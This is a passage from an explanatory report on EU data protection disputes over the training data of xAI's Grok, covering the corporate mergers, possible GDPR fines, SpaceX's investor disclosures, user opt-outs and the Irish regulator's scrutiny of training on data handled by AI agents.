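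## The merger of X with xAI, and the dispute over newer data (March 2025 to December 2026)

On 28 March 2025, two weeks before the DPC announced its inquiry, Musk wrote on X that xAI had bought the social network. X's owners received shares instead of cash. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, which was $45 billion less $12 billion of debt. Musk controlled both companies, so the valuations are weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid. He called the two companies' futures "intertwined" and said they would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent".

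The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* suggested that the purchase might have prompted the inquiry. The timing fits, but the DPC did not mention the merger in its announcement, and it had been working on the legal questions since the previous September. The Board's opinion of December 2024 is a more likely trigger. The merger also does not explain why X's Irish company changed its name that week. According to the DPC, X had told it about the new name, which was part of the rebranding from Twitter, on 25 March, three days before Musk's post.

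SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, and with it X, on 2 February 2026. The deal was another exchange of shares, which valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's shareholders received about one SpaceX share for every seven xAI shares. SpaceX listed on the stock market on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). xAI's website has since carried the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI, but the models are still called Grok.

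### What common ownership changed for users' posts

Before the merger, X passed data to xAI, a separate company that it called a service provider. Afterwards the same shareholders owned the posts and the models, so X had no commercial reason to withhold data from xAI or charge for it.

The legal position changed much less. The GDPR has no general exemption for sharing data within a corporate group, and each company in the group needs its own legal ground for processing personal data. Under the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a group may have a legitimate interest in passing data between its companies for "internal administrative purposes". That might cover a shared customer database, but it is unlikely to cover training a commercial chatbot. The rules on sending data outside the EEA still apply when X's Irish company sends posts to a sister company in the United States.

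The Irish company was still the controller for European users two weeks after the merger, when the DPC named it as the subject of the inquiry. The DPC limited the inquiry to the part of Grok's training data that this company controlled. But a company is a controller only if it makes the decisions in practice, even if the contracts or the privacy policy name it as one. If the Irish company chooses which posts to release and xAI decides how to train on them, they may be joint controllers, or each may be responsible for its own steps.

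If all the important decisions were made in the United States, X could lose the benefit of dealing mainly with one regulator. The European Data Protection Board said in February 2024 that a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it makes the decisions about processing personal data and has the power to carry them out. Otherwise there is no lead authority, and every national regulator can act for itself. X therefore has good reason to keep real decisions in Dublin, but this becomes harder as Grok's development merges with the rest of SpaceX.

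The merger helps X argue that users now expect their posts to train Grok, because someone who posts in 2026 is more likely to know that X and Grok belong together than someone who posted in 2024. This argument works only for new posts, and it leaves the question of purpose limitation open. SpaceX (2026) did not help X on that question when it told investors that AI accounted for $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion market it hoped to serve, since those figures make Grok look more like the group's main business than a feature of X.

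### How large a fine could be

A regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the GDPR's main principles, including the need for a legal basis for processing personal data. The Decoder noted that the DPC's last fine against X, in 2020, was €450,000.

The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in February 2025 that the turnover can be that of the whole corporate group. The case was about ILVA, a Danish furniture chain that belonged to a larger retail group. The Board's guidelines use the financial year before the regulator's decision, not the year of the infringement. If the DPC decided in 2027, it would use turnover from 2026, when SpaceX owned X for eleven months.

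That could make the maximum much higher. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, had revenue of $4.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026). Four such quarters would total $17.2 billion, and 4% of that is $688 million, without counting revenue from rockets, AI or X. A hypothetical company with a turnover of $3 billion would face a maximum of $120 million.

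X has a reasonable argument for the lower figure. EU data protection law borrows its idea of a corporate group from competition law, and the Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a 2014 competition case. YKK, the zip manufacturer, had bought a company that was already in a cartel. The court held that the limit on the fine for the years before the purchase depended on the smaller company's own turnover. X could likewise argue that SpaceX's revenue is irrelevant to training in the summer of 2024, before both of X's changes of owner. The argument would be weaker for any training that continued after February 2026. Any fine must also be proportionate to the infringement, so it may be below the maximum.

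### What SpaceX has told investors

SpaceX had to describe its risks before it could sell shares to the public, and it was more direct about X's posts than X had been with its users in 2024. In its amended prospectus of June 2026, the *S-1/A*, SpaceX warned that a fall in the number of X's users, or in the volume or quality of their posts, could affect the development of its AI product, which relies partly on X's data and on what people post there. It also warned that it could be liable for privacy violations if it lacked sufficient rights to the datasets behind its models.

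Elsewhere in its prospectus, SpaceX counted "access to real-time data on X" as part of a strategic advantage. This may refer to Grok's ability to search posts, which doesn't require training on them. The warning about development is better evidence of training, but it gives no quantities and doesn't separate Europeans' posts from others'. X had about 350 million posts a day in the year to March 2026, or roughly 128 billion in total.

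The prospectus also mentioned the Irish regulator, but press coverage of that mention was about a different case. *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) quoted a passage about an inquiry into the data of Europeans, "including children", and Grok's generative functions on X. This matches the inquiry into sexualised images that the DPC opened in February 2026. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, also said that SpaceX gave the February inquiry as its example. In that draft, SpaceX told investors that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries.

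In its first quarterly report as a listed company, SpaceX set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs, MLex reported. The disputes involved privacy, deepfakes and intellectual property in the United States and Europe, so the total is not an estimate of an Irish fine.

SpaceX already knew that a government might treat Musk's companies as one. In August 2024, before SpaceX owned X, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by X. SpaceX warned in the prospectus that this could happen again.

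### X's terms and the opt-outs

X made its claim to users' posts more explicit several months before the merger. Its terms of service from 15 November 2024 gave it a licence to use people's content to train its AI models, "whether generative or another type". Such a licence deals mainly with copyright. It is not consent under the GDPR, which must be specific and freely given, so X still needs legitimate interests or another legal ground to use Europeans' personal data.

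The privacy policy of the same date allowed X to share information with outside "collaborators", who might use it to train their own AI models unless the user had opted out. This made it possible for X to sell posts as training data, as Reddit had done. The terms also set damages of $15,000 for every million posts a person accessed beyond a daily limit, which protected the value of the posts X might sell.

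In June 2025, a little over two months after the merger, X changed its developer agreement to ban using its content to train or fine-tune "a foundation or frontier model". Developers who build apps on X's data therefore need a separate deal to train a rival to Grok on it. The ban protects xAI's advantage and benefits users only incidentally, because their posts remain available to Grok.

X kept the opt-out for users in Europe and elsewhere, and moved it to a settings page called "Grok & Third-party Collaborators". The permission is still on unless the user switches it off. The setting covers users' posts and their conversations with Grok on X, so people who use Grok through xAI's own website or app have to change a separate setting there. Neither setting removes anything from a model that xAI has already trained.

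### What xAI discloses about its training data

xAI's descriptions of its data are too general for users to learn whether it took their posts. Its account of Grok 4, published in August 2025, lists public internet data, data that other companies produced for xAI, data from users or contractors, and data that xAI generated itself. Posts on X could belong to the first category or the third.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include personal information. xAI sued California three days before the law took effect. It argued that details of its datasets are trade secrets, that forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation, and that the law compels speech in violation of the First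 Amendment.

The trade secret argument has some merit, because a precise list of datasets could show a competitor what to collect. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and xAI's use of posts from X is already public knowledge. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Even full compliance would do little to help European users, since a company can state that its data include personal information without revealing whose.

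In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX had also discussed buying the customer records of failed startups to train Grok. Constantin pointed out that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell rights it never had. Its customers gave it their details to receive a service, and most would be surprised to find them in a chatbot's training data. They would also be harder to notify than X's users, who still have accounts.

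On an earnings call in August, SpaceX (2026) also said that Grok 5, due by the end of the year, would incorporate "the entire corpus of SpaceX data". This might mean engineering records from rockets and satellites, which would raise few privacy problems. If it included Starlink customers' data, SpaceX would need a legal basis for using that too.

### Grok Bot and people who never used it

The most recent dispute concerns an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), published on 11 August, offered subscribers "AI teammates" with their own computer in the cloud. The bots sign into the tools a person already uses, work across apps and inboxes, and remember earlier conversations. By the end of August they could also work inside X. An illustration in GadgetBond's *Grok Bot now works with X* (2026) shows a user asking for a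 summary of their bookmarks, which other X users cannot see.

An agent like this inevitably handles information about other people. *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026) quoted the company's examples of its own use, which included processing invoices from Gmail, entering notes from call transcripts into a sales database, and recruiting. Suppose a self-employed plumber emails an invoice to a business that uses a bot. The bot opens the email, reads her name, address and bank details, and enters them into the accounts, as an office assistant would. But if the company that runs the bot then trains a model on a record of the task, it has used the plumber's details for something that neither she nor her customer needed.

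She has no setting to change. Her customer may be able to opt out, but has little reason to think of her when doing so. The GDPR normally requires a company that obtains someone's data from another source to inform that person within a month. SpaceX might well invoke the exception for cases where this would take disproportionate effort, since writing to everyone who has ever emailed a customer would be a large task and itself intrusive. But the difficulty of telling people is also a reason not to train on their data.

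Responsibility also changes between the two steps. While the bot processes the invoice, the business is the controller and the bot's provider is probably its processor. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground, which the business's instruction to pay a plumber would not provide.

EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (17 November 2026) summarised a POLITICO report that X had used material about other people, gathered through Grok Bot, to train AI models. The DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice. Grok Bot had been available for fourteen weeks.

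Some coverage made this sound like a wider ban. The headline of Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* announced that Irish regulators had stopped Grok's training, though the rest of the headline limited this to other people's data, for the time being. EconoTimes described a request and a suspension, but no court order, and did not mention deleting the data or retraining a model. X's 2024 promise covered a narrower set of data, but X made it to a judge, who could have punished a breach. X could end a voluntary pause more easily, although the DPC could then return to the High Court.

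The merger has also made it less clear which company is responsible. EconoTimes described Grok Bot as X's agent, and the DPC addressed its request to X, but SpaceX's AI business launched the product and sells it partly to subscribers of Cursor, a programming tool. If the DPC received a complaint, it would have to establish which company decided to train on the data.

The number of people affected may grow. In *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), published two weeks before the reported pause, SpaceXSI announced that it was bringing the bots into Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls, and said that they "learn from everyone they work with". This need not mean training, because a bot can store notes about colleagues and look them up later without changing the model. Notes are also easier to delete than what a model has learned in training. But a colleague who joins a call with someone else's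 bot has little control over the notes it keeps.

### The DPC's statement of 4 December 2026

Less than three weeks after the report about Grok Bot, the DPC published a statement on AI agents and training. In the preceding weeks, it had held talks with several global technology companies. According to the DPC, several of them had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private message services, but had given "clear commitments" not to do so.

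The DPC did not name the companies, and Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* also called them unnamed. X may be among them, since the DPC is its lead authority and had just raised a similar problem with X. But the statement describes companies that "had originally planned" to use private messages, while X had reportedly already trained on material from its agent. Without a source connecting X to the commitments, this report does not attribute them to X.

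The DPC was far firmer about private messages than it has been about public posts. It let Meta and LinkedIn train on public posts with an opt-out, though it did not approve the training. It said that training on private communications is "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and ..." and does not comply with the GDPR, and it mentioned no opt-out that would make it acceptable. The difference is easy to justify, because the author of a public post has chosen a wide audience, while someone who sends an email has chosen a particular reader and may not know that an agent will read it too.

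The commitment plainly covers the emails and direct messages that Grok Bot handles, and probably covers private Slack conversations. A company could argue that it does not cover sales databases, shared documents or video call transcripts, because these are not message services. But they may contain equally personal information, and the company would still need a legal ground to use them.

The DPC had secured commitments from several companies on special category data, such as health records, but was still in talks. Its position was also less absolute, since it did not rule out training that fully complies with the GDPR. Compliance is difficult with an AI agent, because a person who connects one to an inbox gives it access to everything in it, including a friend's message about an illness that the friend has not made public.

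The statement covers only training, so an agent may still read the friend's message to answer it. The DPC said it would continue to assess other data protection issues that agents raise. Tsai, who wrote that he did not trust xAI or Meta with his data, guessed that most people would "throw caution to the wind" to get the benefits of agents. If he is right, the people who write to them will also bear some of the risk.
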